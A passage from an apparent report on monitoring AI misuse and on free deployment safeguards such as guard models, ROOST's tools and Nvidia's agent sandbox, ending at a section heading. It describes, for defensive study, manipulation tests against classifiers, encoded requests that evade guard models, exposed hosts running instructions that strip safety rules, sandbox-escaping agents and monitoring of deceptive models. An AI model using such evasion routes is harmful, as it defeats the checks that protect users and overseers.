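METR mostly judged whether Anthropic would notice its own models misbehaving. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm of this kind less likely in customers' use than in its own, and the Risk Report's appendix on monitoring covers internal use. A company could be poor at catching a deceptive agent and still be good at catching credit-card thieves. But outsiders have even less evidence about how Anthropic monitors customers, and METR's experience suggests that they shouldn't assume the unpublished evidence is better.

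### Who keeps the data

Finding patterns over time requires keeping conversations. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026 and applied it on every cloud platform that offered the model. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing could accept the rule or stay with older models.

Many customers couldn't accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts, and the law often restricts who can read legal advice or reports on drug safety. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, these customers objected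 to Anthropic's staff doing the review, not to review itself.

OpenAI offered an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic had worked on the design with banks for months, so it didn't simply copy OpenAI, but the prospect of losing customers probably gave both companies a reason to hurry.

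With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any flag goes to the customer's own staff.

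Private Safety Processing also leaves the content with the customer. OpenAI is developing a second option, in which it stores the content but only the customer has the keys. The main difference is that OpenAI still receives a limited signal about each alert and can act on it.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
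| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who sees the alerts | The customer; Anthropic's staff need not review them | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| Who decides what to do | The customer's staff follow up the flag | OpenAI can restrict access, and the customer can appeal |

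Customers can sometimes review alerts better than the provider can. If an alert reports an attack on a bank's servers, the bank can check whether it hired somebody to test them that week. An outsider who read the same exchange might wrongly cut the bank off. But the customer needs staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security points out. A large bank already has such a team, while the tutoring firm would have to give the job to one of its six staff, who might check the alerts only once a week.

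The arrangement works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. If the dating-app studio had qualified for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert about its 4,700 invented people would have gone to the studio itself. Anthropic can reduce this danger by choosing carefully which customers are eligible. OpenAI's design deals with it more directly, because OpenAI would at least learn that a serious alert had occurred and could end the studio's access.

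But OpenAI would have to make that decision without reading any messages. If the software has confused a novelist's research with real fraud, OpenAI can't tell from the category and severity alone. A customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant content, but that means giving up some privacy to correct the provider's mistake.

Provider staff who no longer read flagged conversations also learn less from them. Anthropic's investigators use cases such as the chikungunya platform to improve detection for everybody. Both companies promise to find patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare one customer's stored data with another's. It would need to do this to detect a thief who used keys from five companies for different parts of the same attack.

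*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recommends asking where a company stores data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Both companies have been fairly clear about where they store data. The retention period is less clear, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its rolling window or argued that 30 days is the right period. This matters because an attacker could spread the steps of a plan over a longer time than the data is kept. The activist with the stolen keys operated for a month, about as long as Anthropic's standard retention period.

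Anthropic is introducing the new system in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 for their own internal business without data retention, though Anthropic may withdraw the option. Real-time classifiers still screen this traffic, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored data that it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. The added risk may be small because Anthropic selects the customers and excludes most public products, but someone who stole a customer's key could also use the model without data retention.

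### What threat reports can show

Most public evidence about monitoring comes from the providers' own threat reports. A well-documented case shows that a kind of misuse is possible and how people go about it. It can also reveal a failure to stop misuse sooner, as when Anthropic reported that attackers had used one stolen key for roughly three weeks.

Outside evidence supports some of the cases Anthropic has reported. Anthropic described Russian spies who took over hotel wi-fi systems to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had published its own account of the same method in July 2026. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the propaganda in the Central African Republic. Most readers can't check the other cases, because Anthropic can't publish its users' conversations.

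The reports are much less useful for measuring how common misuse is. Anthropic selected the cases in the September report because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. The 832 banned accounts are a fuller collection, but include only those Anthropic caught. If the number doubled next year, misuse might have doubled, or the detectors might have improved. A provider that stopped looking for misuse would have no cases to report, so its product could seem the safest.

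A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding it. Suppose its software catches 800 abusive accounts, and outside researchers separately find 50, 40 of which the software had already caught. The software seems to catch 80% of abusive accounts, so the true total would be about 1,000. The estimate is too low if some accounts are hard for both to find, which is likely with careful criminals. Even so, it would be more informative to the public than a count of bans.

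In its September report, Anthropic said it had found almost no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards are one possible explanation, and there is some evidence for this, since people at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable after its safeguards spoiled their attempts. But Fable 5 was released only in June and the report covers cases up to August, so people had little time to misuse it and investigators had little time to catch them. Mythos was never open to the public, so fewer people had the chance to misuse it.

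A provider also sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can see somebody write propaganda with Claude but can't follow it after publication, so it relies on outside data to judge how many people the propaganda reached. Most of the propaganda in the September report reached little or no real audience. Anthropic credits early disruption in several cases, which may be right, but many influence campaigns fail even when nobody disrupts them. A list of cases also can't show what the same people would have managed without Claude.

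The providers have an interest in how readers interpret the cases. In the September report, Anthropic argued that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention and vetted users, at a time when customers were resisting its retention rule. This interest is a reason to want figures on false alarms and wrongly banned customers alongside the successes, though it doesn't make the cases false.

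### Sharing information between companies

Each company sees a different part of an operation. In the dating-app case, Claude held the conversations, another developer's model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model made the profile pictures. Apple and Google reviewed the apps for their stores. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI developers and gave Apple and Google details of how the studio had hidden features from their reviewers. It published a shorter list of web domains and other technical traces for everyone else.

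Sharing findings can also reveal what happens after a model refuses a request. The platform behind the chikungunya application automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. These would have looked to the competitor like ordinary questions from biologists, but Anthropic knew that its own model had turned them down. It shared its findings with the affected companies and with governments.

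This kind of cooperation is largely discretionary. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence "where appropriate", which leaves it free to keep quiet about a case that would embarrass it or help a rival. Privacy protections also limit the information a provider has to pass on. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have only a category and a severity unless the customer volunteered more. And if providers share names freely, one company's mistake could lock an innocent customer out of several services.

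Published information also goes out of date. An attacker can replace a web domain in minutes. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer, but attackers read them too and can learn what to avoid. Companies therefore have good reason to share the most useful details only with partners they trust.

Some of the companies that could use this information are themselves suspected of misuse. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and other Chinese developers of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic is unlikely to explain its detection methods to them. Yet Alibaba and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI abroad, also develop open-weight models that small firms run themselves.

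If the tutoring firm runs one of those models, it can read the public reports and block the listed domains. But the reports cover spies and data thieves, and few people who abuse a maths tutor will be among them. The firm would benefit more from knowing whether a pupil it banned had already caused trouble at another tutoring company, but it would have to arrange to share this information itself and get the schools to agree.

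## Deployment tools that have been released for others to use

The tutoring firm would have to organise that exchange with its competitors without outside help. For most other safeguards, it can start from a tool that a larger organisation has built and released. Some of these organisations offer a service that runs on their own computers, and others publish a classifier, a written policy or ordinary software for deployers to use themselves.

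| What the deployer gets | Example | Maker and date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Moderation endpoint | OpenAI, image version 2024 | Free |
| Downloadable classifier | Llama Guard | Meta, 2023 | Meta's Llama licence |
| | ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | Google's Gemma terms |
| | WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| | Granite Guardian | IBM, 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| | Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
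| | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| | Shieldstral | Mistral, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Written policy | Teen safety policies | OpenAI, March 2026 | Open source |
| Software that joins checks together | NeMo Guardrails | Nvidia, 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Rules engine | Osprey | Discord and ROOST, 2025 | Open source |
| Review console | Coop | ROOST, 2026 | Open source |
| Evaluation software | Garak | Derczynski and colleagues, 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
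| Restricted environment for agents | OpenShell | Nvidia, March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma carry usage rules like those of the models they grew out of, which shouldn't trouble a maths tutor.

### Services, classifiers and software

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is probably the easiest of these tools to adopt. A firm sends it text or an image and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. The text can come from any model, including one the firm runs itself.

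OpenAI's model writes its answer whatever the scores are, and the customer's own code has to block any answer that shouldn't be shown. If the tutor displays text as it writes, the scores come too late to do this, because they arrive only with the complete answer. An appropriate refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI keeps upgrading the classifier, so a threshold that works now may need adjusting within months. A school that can't send children's messages to another company can't use the service.

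A downloadable classifier lets a firm keep messages on its own machines. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, trace this kind of tool back to the first Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta trained on examples of six kinds of harm. Among later guard models, WildGuard also detects whether a model refused, which helps a deployer count needless refusals, and Granite Guardian checks for unsupported statements in answers that draw on retrieved documents. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and covers up to 119 languages and dialects, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival guard model from the software company ServiceNow. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", that a strict deployer can treat as unsafe.

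Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most open safety models released in 2026 read a policy that the deployer supplies. Shieldstral takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, so a firm has to ask a separate question for each of its rules. One example in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) is "Is this image safe to show to a minor?" The model returns the probability that the answer is yes, without written reasoning, and runs on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

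Other software connects the checks. NeMo Guardrails lets a developer specify which checks run on a user's message, on any documents the system retrieves and on the answer. Mozilla.ai has a similar tool that can call OpenAI's hosted classifier, described in *OpenAI Moderation*. Such software saves developers from writing the connecting code themselves, but it doesn't improve the checks. For testing, Garak automatically probes a model for known weaknesses, and Stepanov and Smechov have released software for comparing safety classifiers.

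### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model, on October 29, 2025. It is related to Safety Reasoner, a classifier that reads a policy and applies it to content on OpenAI's own products. The model comes in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and answers faster. Both handle only text.

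The deployer gives the model a policy and the content to check against it, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The deployer can also set how much the model reasons. A video game forum, for example, could supply a policy on posts about cheating, which a general list of harms is unlikely to include.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, with a general reasoning model, and with the gpt-oss models OpenAI built them from.

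| Model | Every policy applied correctly | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The low percentages come from a hard test. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model got all of them right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

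The extra training added about 14 percentage points to the larger model's score. OpenAI's internal tool still scores six points higher on this test, but the difference on the two public test sets is small. A deployer who can't afford the larger model loses less than three points by using the smaller one, which did slightly better on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot.

OpenAI states two limits of its policy-reading classifier, both already known from other classifiers of this kind. A classifier trained on enough good examples can be more accurate, and using the policy-reading one to check everything on a large platform can take too much time and computing power.

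The evaluation also shows that the model's written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the deployer's policy, so a reviewer can't assume that the explanation reflects that policy. It also reveals a problem with manipulation, which matters because the text these models judge often comes from people with a reason to trick them. OpenAI nevertheless considers resistance to manipulation less important here because it intends the models for internal use, not as chatbots.

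One of OpenAI's tests has the same layout as ordinary use, with the deployer's instructions in one message and the user's text in another. The instructions forbid the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it do so anyway. The larger safeguard model refused 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss models. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the figures don't measure how often a pupil could get a false verdict of "safe", but they are a good reason to measure that rate before relying on the model.

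### What the deployer still has to supply

OpenAI provides no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so ServiceNow's researchers had to write one before they could compare the model with their own AprielGuard.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions for the model, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and short borderline examples. For a rule against help with weapons, the tutoring firm might list a request for a pipe bomb recipe as a violation and a history question about how the Gunpowder Plot was supposed to work as permitted. The policy also has to specify the exact form of the answer, such as a single 0 or 1, and which rule takes priority if two conflict.

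A policy seems to work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page. The model can process much longer policies but may apply them less reliably, and adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI advises against words such as "usually", but they are hard to avoid because many sensible rules have exceptions. For these rules, it recommends sending unclear cases to a person, whom the firm using the model must provide.

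The firm then needs a computer to run the classifier, ideally a filter that uses less compute to screen inputs first, and code that acts on the result. It also needs its own test cases. Ponak explains that a policy-reading model can do well on a public test because its built-in definition of harm happens to match the test's rules, then fail when a deployer's rules differ. For example, a deployer may forbid its tutor to complete graded homework, even though most people wouldn't call homework help harmful.

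On March 24, 2026, OpenAI published six policies for products that teenagers use. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general safety goal into precise rules, a problem the policies partly address. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The children's charity Common Sense Media and the organisation everyone.ai advised on the policies.

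The policy on dangerous activities, for example, allows the question "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?", about a craze for taking too much of an allergy medicine, but forbids daring a friend to hold their breath until they pass out. The firm can edit the policy and paste it into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model.

None of the six policies is specifically about suicide or self-harm, where the firm most needs help. The firm could use the self-harm categories of OpenAI's hosted service, or a separate suicide prevention classifier from the Canadian research institute Mila. OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and encourages developers to add to them, but a small firm that installed all six could easily think it had covered the main dangers.

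### ROOST

Mila's classifier is available through Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that builds and maintains free safety software. ROOST launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and Google's parent company, Alphabet, backed it, and it had raised more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Camille François, its founding president, put the figure at $28 million in *Launching ROOST*.

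ROOST announced its two main programs, Osprey and Coop, in July 2025. The chat platform Discord built Osprey and donated it, and ROOST acquired the technology for Coop from a company called Cove.

Osprey applies a deployer's rules to a stream of events, such as sign-ups and messages, and helps investigators look for patterns. The tutoring firm could write a rule to suspend any new account that shares a network address with a banned one and sends fifty messages in its first minute. Osprey can therefore give a small deployer some account monitoring, although the firm would still see only its own pupils.

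Coop is for the people who review what the software finds. It sends each flagged item to the right reviewer with some context, records the decision and carries it out. It can also file reports of child sexual abuse material directly with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026. The two programs still run separately, but ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes plans to connect them so that reviewers' decisions can improve the automatic rules.

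The social network Bluesky uses Osprey on more than 45 million events a day, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, and Discord uses it too. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* also lists the messaging network Matrix as a user, but according to *ROOST at FOSDEM 2026*, Matrix's foundation was only testing Osprey in early 2026. Kyodo, a small messaging platform, uses Coop. These are mainly places where people talk to each other, so a firm that runs a chatbot would have to adapt the tools more.

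ROOST also runs the Model Community, which it started alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 after months of joint work with OpenAI. Members share advice, test results and "policy packs", which are well-written policies that others can copy. According to ROOST, the collection has since grown to include Shieldstral and several models from Roblox, one of which detects personal information. In November 2026, ROOST began a study of the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. Deployers will need that kind of evidence to choose among the many free classifiers.

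### Nvidia's platform for agents

A classifier assesses text, but when a model can also open files and run programs, a deployer may want to limit what it can do, regardless of what it writes. Nvidia released OpenShell for this purpose at its GTC conference in March 2026 (Waters, 2026, *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*).

Nvidia's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. If the tutoring firm added an agent to mark essays, it could let the agent read one folder and contact only the school's server. The agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program, which blocks all other destinations. The rules on files and on what programs may do are fixed when the sandbox starts, but the firm can change the network rules while the agent works. The agent uses a placeholder instead of the school's password, and OpenShell substitutes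 the real password only at an approved address, so a leaked placeholder is useless.

These limits don't depend on the agent behaving well. Nvidia (2026) compares them to the way web browsers became safer, by isolating each page instead of trusting whoever wrote it. But OpenShell can't check whether an allowed action is a good idea, so the marking agent could still give every essay the wrong mark and send the results to an approved server.

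On September 28, 2026, after the summer's agent break-ins, Nvidia made OpenShell part of a larger Open Agent Safety Platform. The main addition was Sentry, a watchdog that sits between the agent and the model it relies on. Sentry runs on a separate processor, so an agent that took over the main computer shouldn't be able to disable it. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

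OpenShell, the sandbox, works on ordinary processors, but Sentry, the watchdog, is available only on Nvidia's own servers for now, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. HotHardware also found few details of what Sentry's "threat detection" involves. The tutoring firm can use OpenShell for free but would have to buy or rent particular Nvidia hardware to use Sentry, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to recommend both.

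More than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technology, though their involvement varies widely. IT-Online reports that SpaceXAI uses it for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models, while Citi and JPMorganChase are collaborating with Nvidia on shared tools. Google, OpenAI, Meta, AMD and Intel were missing from the list of organisations at launch. HotHardware attributes their absence to their competition with Nvidia in AI chips.

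### What companies keep back

OpenAI acknowledges that its teen policies do not reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards, but doesn't explain what it left out or why. It also has not released the more accurate Safety Reasoner, and it offers its classifier for images of child sexual abuse only to approved organisations. Some reasons for withholding tools are commercial. For example, the company Zentropi has released the text version of its CoPE-B classifier but reserves the image version for subscribers.

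For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI gives a partial reason. It trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional data on biology or cybersecurity, so it could conclude that its earlier estimates of the worst harm people could do with gpt-oss also applied to the new models. This kept the release safer, but deployers got no special help with recognising requests about biological weapons or hacking, where a missed request could do the most damage.

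Companies say less about their other choices, but two reasons seem likely. A precise policy on biological weapons has to separate dangerous details from harmless ones, so an attacker could learn from it which details matter. A classifier's training data can also be dangerous in itself. ServiceNow used language models without the usual restrictions to produce enough harmful text for AprielGuard, and a similar collection about weapons would be very dangerous to publish.

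Account signals, such as payment details and network addresses, are personal data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Detection logic becomes less effective once attackers know it. Even with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep their own data, Anthropic runs the detection itself.

A company can't take back a release. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That permanence helps deployers who build on the release, but it makes publishing a policy riskier for a company that isn't sure whether the policy would help attackers.

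These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. The Allen Institute for AI published the 92,000 labelled examples behind WildGuard, and Stepanov and Smechov used some of them to train a much smaller classifier. *Toward Community-Governed Safety* calls for shared definitions of risk in place of "private policy silos". This seems right for bullying or harmful body ideals, since a clear definition helps deployers a lot and is of little use to a bully. The case for secrecy is much stronger for weapons and customer data. As a result, a small deployer can get good material on everyday harms, but not most of what the large providers know about the rarest and worst ones.

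### Who can switch a safeguard off

A safeguard is removable if the deployer can switch it off, and non-removable if only someone else can. When OpenAI screens requests to a model on its own computers, a tutoring firm that uses the model can't turn the screening off. If the firm instead runs downloaded weights with a guard model beside them, it can easily delete the guard model, and the tutor will keep working.

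A firm can also remove a hosted tool. OpenAI runs the moderation endpoint, but the deploying firm decides whether to call it and whether to act on the scores. Developers likewise decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own screening of its hosted models | The firm and its pupils | OpenAI |
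| Moderation endpoint, called by the firm | Pupils | The firm |
| Guard model beside downloaded weights | Pupils | The firm |
| OpenShell on the firm's server | The firm's agent | The firm |
| Guard model that a cloud company puts in front of an open-weight model | The cloud company's customers | The cloud company |

A safeguard can be very useful even if the deployer can remove it. A pupil can't switch off the firm's filter, and the marking agent isn't supposed to be able to rewrite the rules of its sandbox. These tools protect against users and agents for as long as the deployer keeps them in place, but they don't stop a deployer from misusing the model. A fraudster could run a phishing agent inside OpenShell with a policy that allows it to send email, and the sandbox would still protect the fraudster against accidents.

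The maker of a downloaded tool has no way of noticing when someone misuses it. According to Nvidia's *What is the best open-source runtime for running customer AI agents* (2026), OpenShell sends no prompts, code or usage data back to Nvidia. A school or a bank would want this, but it also means that Nvidia can't find or cut off a fraudster who uses the tool.

Even when a model's weights are open, some users may be unable to remove its safeguards. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for other businesses could put gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it and give customers no way to turn it off. The tool would work much like a provider's own classifier for customers who keep using the service, but anyone who disliked the filter could download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

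## Whether other deployers use the tools, and how well the tools work for them

Deployers can now get a guard model, a set of policies and a sandbox for free, but there is no good figure for how many use them. The evidence comes from surveys, public code, lists of named users and download counts, which each measure something slightly different.

### What surveys, code and downloads can show

Survey results differ widely because the surveys measured different things. Pynt's *GenAI Application Security Report Overview*, based on 250 responses, reports that 54% had "fully deployed" security for language models. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope sponsored, found that only 23% enforced AI security at the point of action. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and on employees following them, and 11% had nothing. According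 to Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), more than half of the organisations building with AI had deployed agent frameworks with cloud permissions and no guardrails.

One company could fit more than one of these descriptions. It might have a filter on its customer chatbot, a written policy for staff and an unguarded agent in its cloud account. Pynt, Netskope and Orca sell security products, so they benefit if readers worry about gaps. None of these figures measures how many deployers run a guard model.

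Developers can less easily exaggerate their use of safeguards when their code is public. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects. At least 143 had a way to require approval or authorisation before certain actions, and at least 107 had a sandbox or something similar. But only eight (5.1%) had tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file that redirect the agent) or similar attacks.

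A control may also cover one route to an action and miss another. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects where an agent that has to ask permission in interactive use might be able to take the same action in another mode without asking. They didn't confirm that any of these gaps were real vulnerabilities. They recorded what the code contains, which doesn't show whether a control works or whether the people who install the project leave it on.

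*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 agents, though some companies may have guardrails they don't describe. Consumer products had built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents left them to the customer. If the tutoring firm built its marking agent on such a platform, it would have to add guardrails itself.

Named users show that a tool can work in a real service. Discord and Bluesky, for example, run Osprey. IBM used detectors from its OneShield system to screen contributions to InstructLab, a public project in which anyone can suggest training examples for a model. *OneShield* (2025) describes a bot that comments on each suspicious contribution and holds it until the project's triage team has checked it. But companies that try a tool and give up rarely announce it, so we can't tell from a list of users how often adoption fails.

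Download counts are easy to find, but it is very hard to tell from them how much a tool is used. A developer's automated tests might download a guard model every time the code changes, adding thousands of downloads for a product with no users, while a cloud company might download the same model once and use it to screen a million conversations. Researchers also download guard models to test them, and some developers try one briefly and never put it into a product. Download counts don't include use of OpenAI's moderation service, which is hosted and needs no download.

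### The exposed Ollama hosts

The largest study of how people run open-weight models looked at Ollama, a free program for running them on one's own computer. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers* in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices. *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 hosts running Ollama, in 130 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach.

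About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code or fetch data. At least 201 hosts, or about 0.1%, had standard instructions that remove a model's safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scan could detect only instructions that a host exposed. An operator who wants no refusals can also download a model already modified not to refuse, which needs no special instructions.

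Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were running at any one time. SentinelLABS observed 36% of them only once, while the most persistent 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily scans, starting in February 2025. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,300 on an average day, and half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Both totals can count the same computer more than once, because an internet provider may give it a new address every few weeks.

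The scan can't show how many hosts ran a safety classifier, because a guard model can run in separate software that a scan of Ollama doesn't detect. Xu and colleagues did collect the names of the models on each host, and none of the ten most common was a guard model. The tenth appeared in about 6% of the daily observations, so no guard model can have appeared under a single name more often than that. Guard models together could have been more common, since deployers may use many different ones.

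A classifier might not help much on these hosts anyway. Suppose the tutoring firm filters every message on its website but leaves Ollama open to the internet. A stranger who finds the open connection can send requests straight to the model, bypassing the filter. The firm first needs a password or a firewall.

The scan also doesn't measure misuse, because the scanners asked each host what it offered and didn't observe other people's requests. SentinelLABS explains how a criminal could use an exposed host to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity, but the scan doesn't show how often this happens. The hosts also vary greatly in how useful they could be to a criminal. In Xu and colleagues' data, the most common model was smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte model that would probably be little help with any serious crime.

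Finally, the scan detects only deployers who left their models open to outsiders. If the tutoring firm kept Ollama closed, it wouldn't appear in the data. Nobody can calculate what share of deployers is careless without knowing how many keep their models closed. The scan does show that thousands of people at any one time run models without the most basic access control, and it seems unlikely that many of them have added a classifier.

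### Independent tests of guard models

Deployers who install a guard model may get less protection than they would expect from its published scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B did best, judging 85.3% of the prompts correctly. But most of the prompts came from public collections, which developers may have used in training. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the 145 prompts written for the study.

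IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That suggestion is generous, because Granite Guardian did about as well as random guessing. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 93%, since 135 of the 145 new prompts were supposed to be refused.

The study used only 145 new prompts, so each score could be off by about eight points in either direction, but that is far too little to explain a drop of 57 points. A bigger problem is that the study's only author also created the new prompts, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the prompts may not be attacks at all. One example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" (tricking people into giving away access or information). A company's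 security training ought to answer that question, so a classifier that allows it has arguably made the right decision.

Young also gave the classifiers instructions chosen for the study and used software to turn their replies into verdicts, which didn't always work. Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so the remaining 38% or so presumably produced replies that the software couldn't read as either verdict. In about 11% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes writing the harmful text it was supposed to catch. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier did this in nearly 14% of cases. A deployer therefore has to decide what its software does when a classifier gives no clear verdict. Blocking the message is safer, but with a classifier this erratic it would also block many harmless messages.

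*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a larger comparison, found more favourable results. It tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on answers from four language models. Three large models labelled each item by majority vote, and people reviewed items for which the models couldn't point to evidence in the text. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 score of 88.4 on prompts and 83.6 on answers, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87.0 and 81.4.

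The table gives Young's accuracy figures on public and new prompts, then the F1 scores on prompts from *TRACE*. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so how the models rank within a column is more informative than a comparison across a row.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | F1 in *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 88.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 86.4 |
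| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 73.1 |

Both studies rank Qwen3Guard and WildGuard well above the ShieldGemma and Llama Guard models on familiar material. Wu and colleagues also took their prompts from public collections, so their results don't contradict Young's finding about new prompts. They found a similar weakness when attackers disguised requests with simple codes. Two of the strongest classifiers, YuFeng-XGuard 8B and PolyGuard 8B, had F1 scores above 84 overall but only 35 and 30 on answers to the disguised requests.

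Many of the studies' other findings conflict. Young found that the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 beat the larger one, while in *TRACE* the larger one won by 25 points. Google's ShieldGemma models also made different kinds of mistakes in the two studies. In Young's test, they missed more than half of the harmful prompts but rarely blocked a harmless one. In *TRACE*, they blocked far too much harmless content. A firm that picked a classifier from either ranking could easily find that it performed quite differently than expected.

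### Why a tool can do worse in other hands

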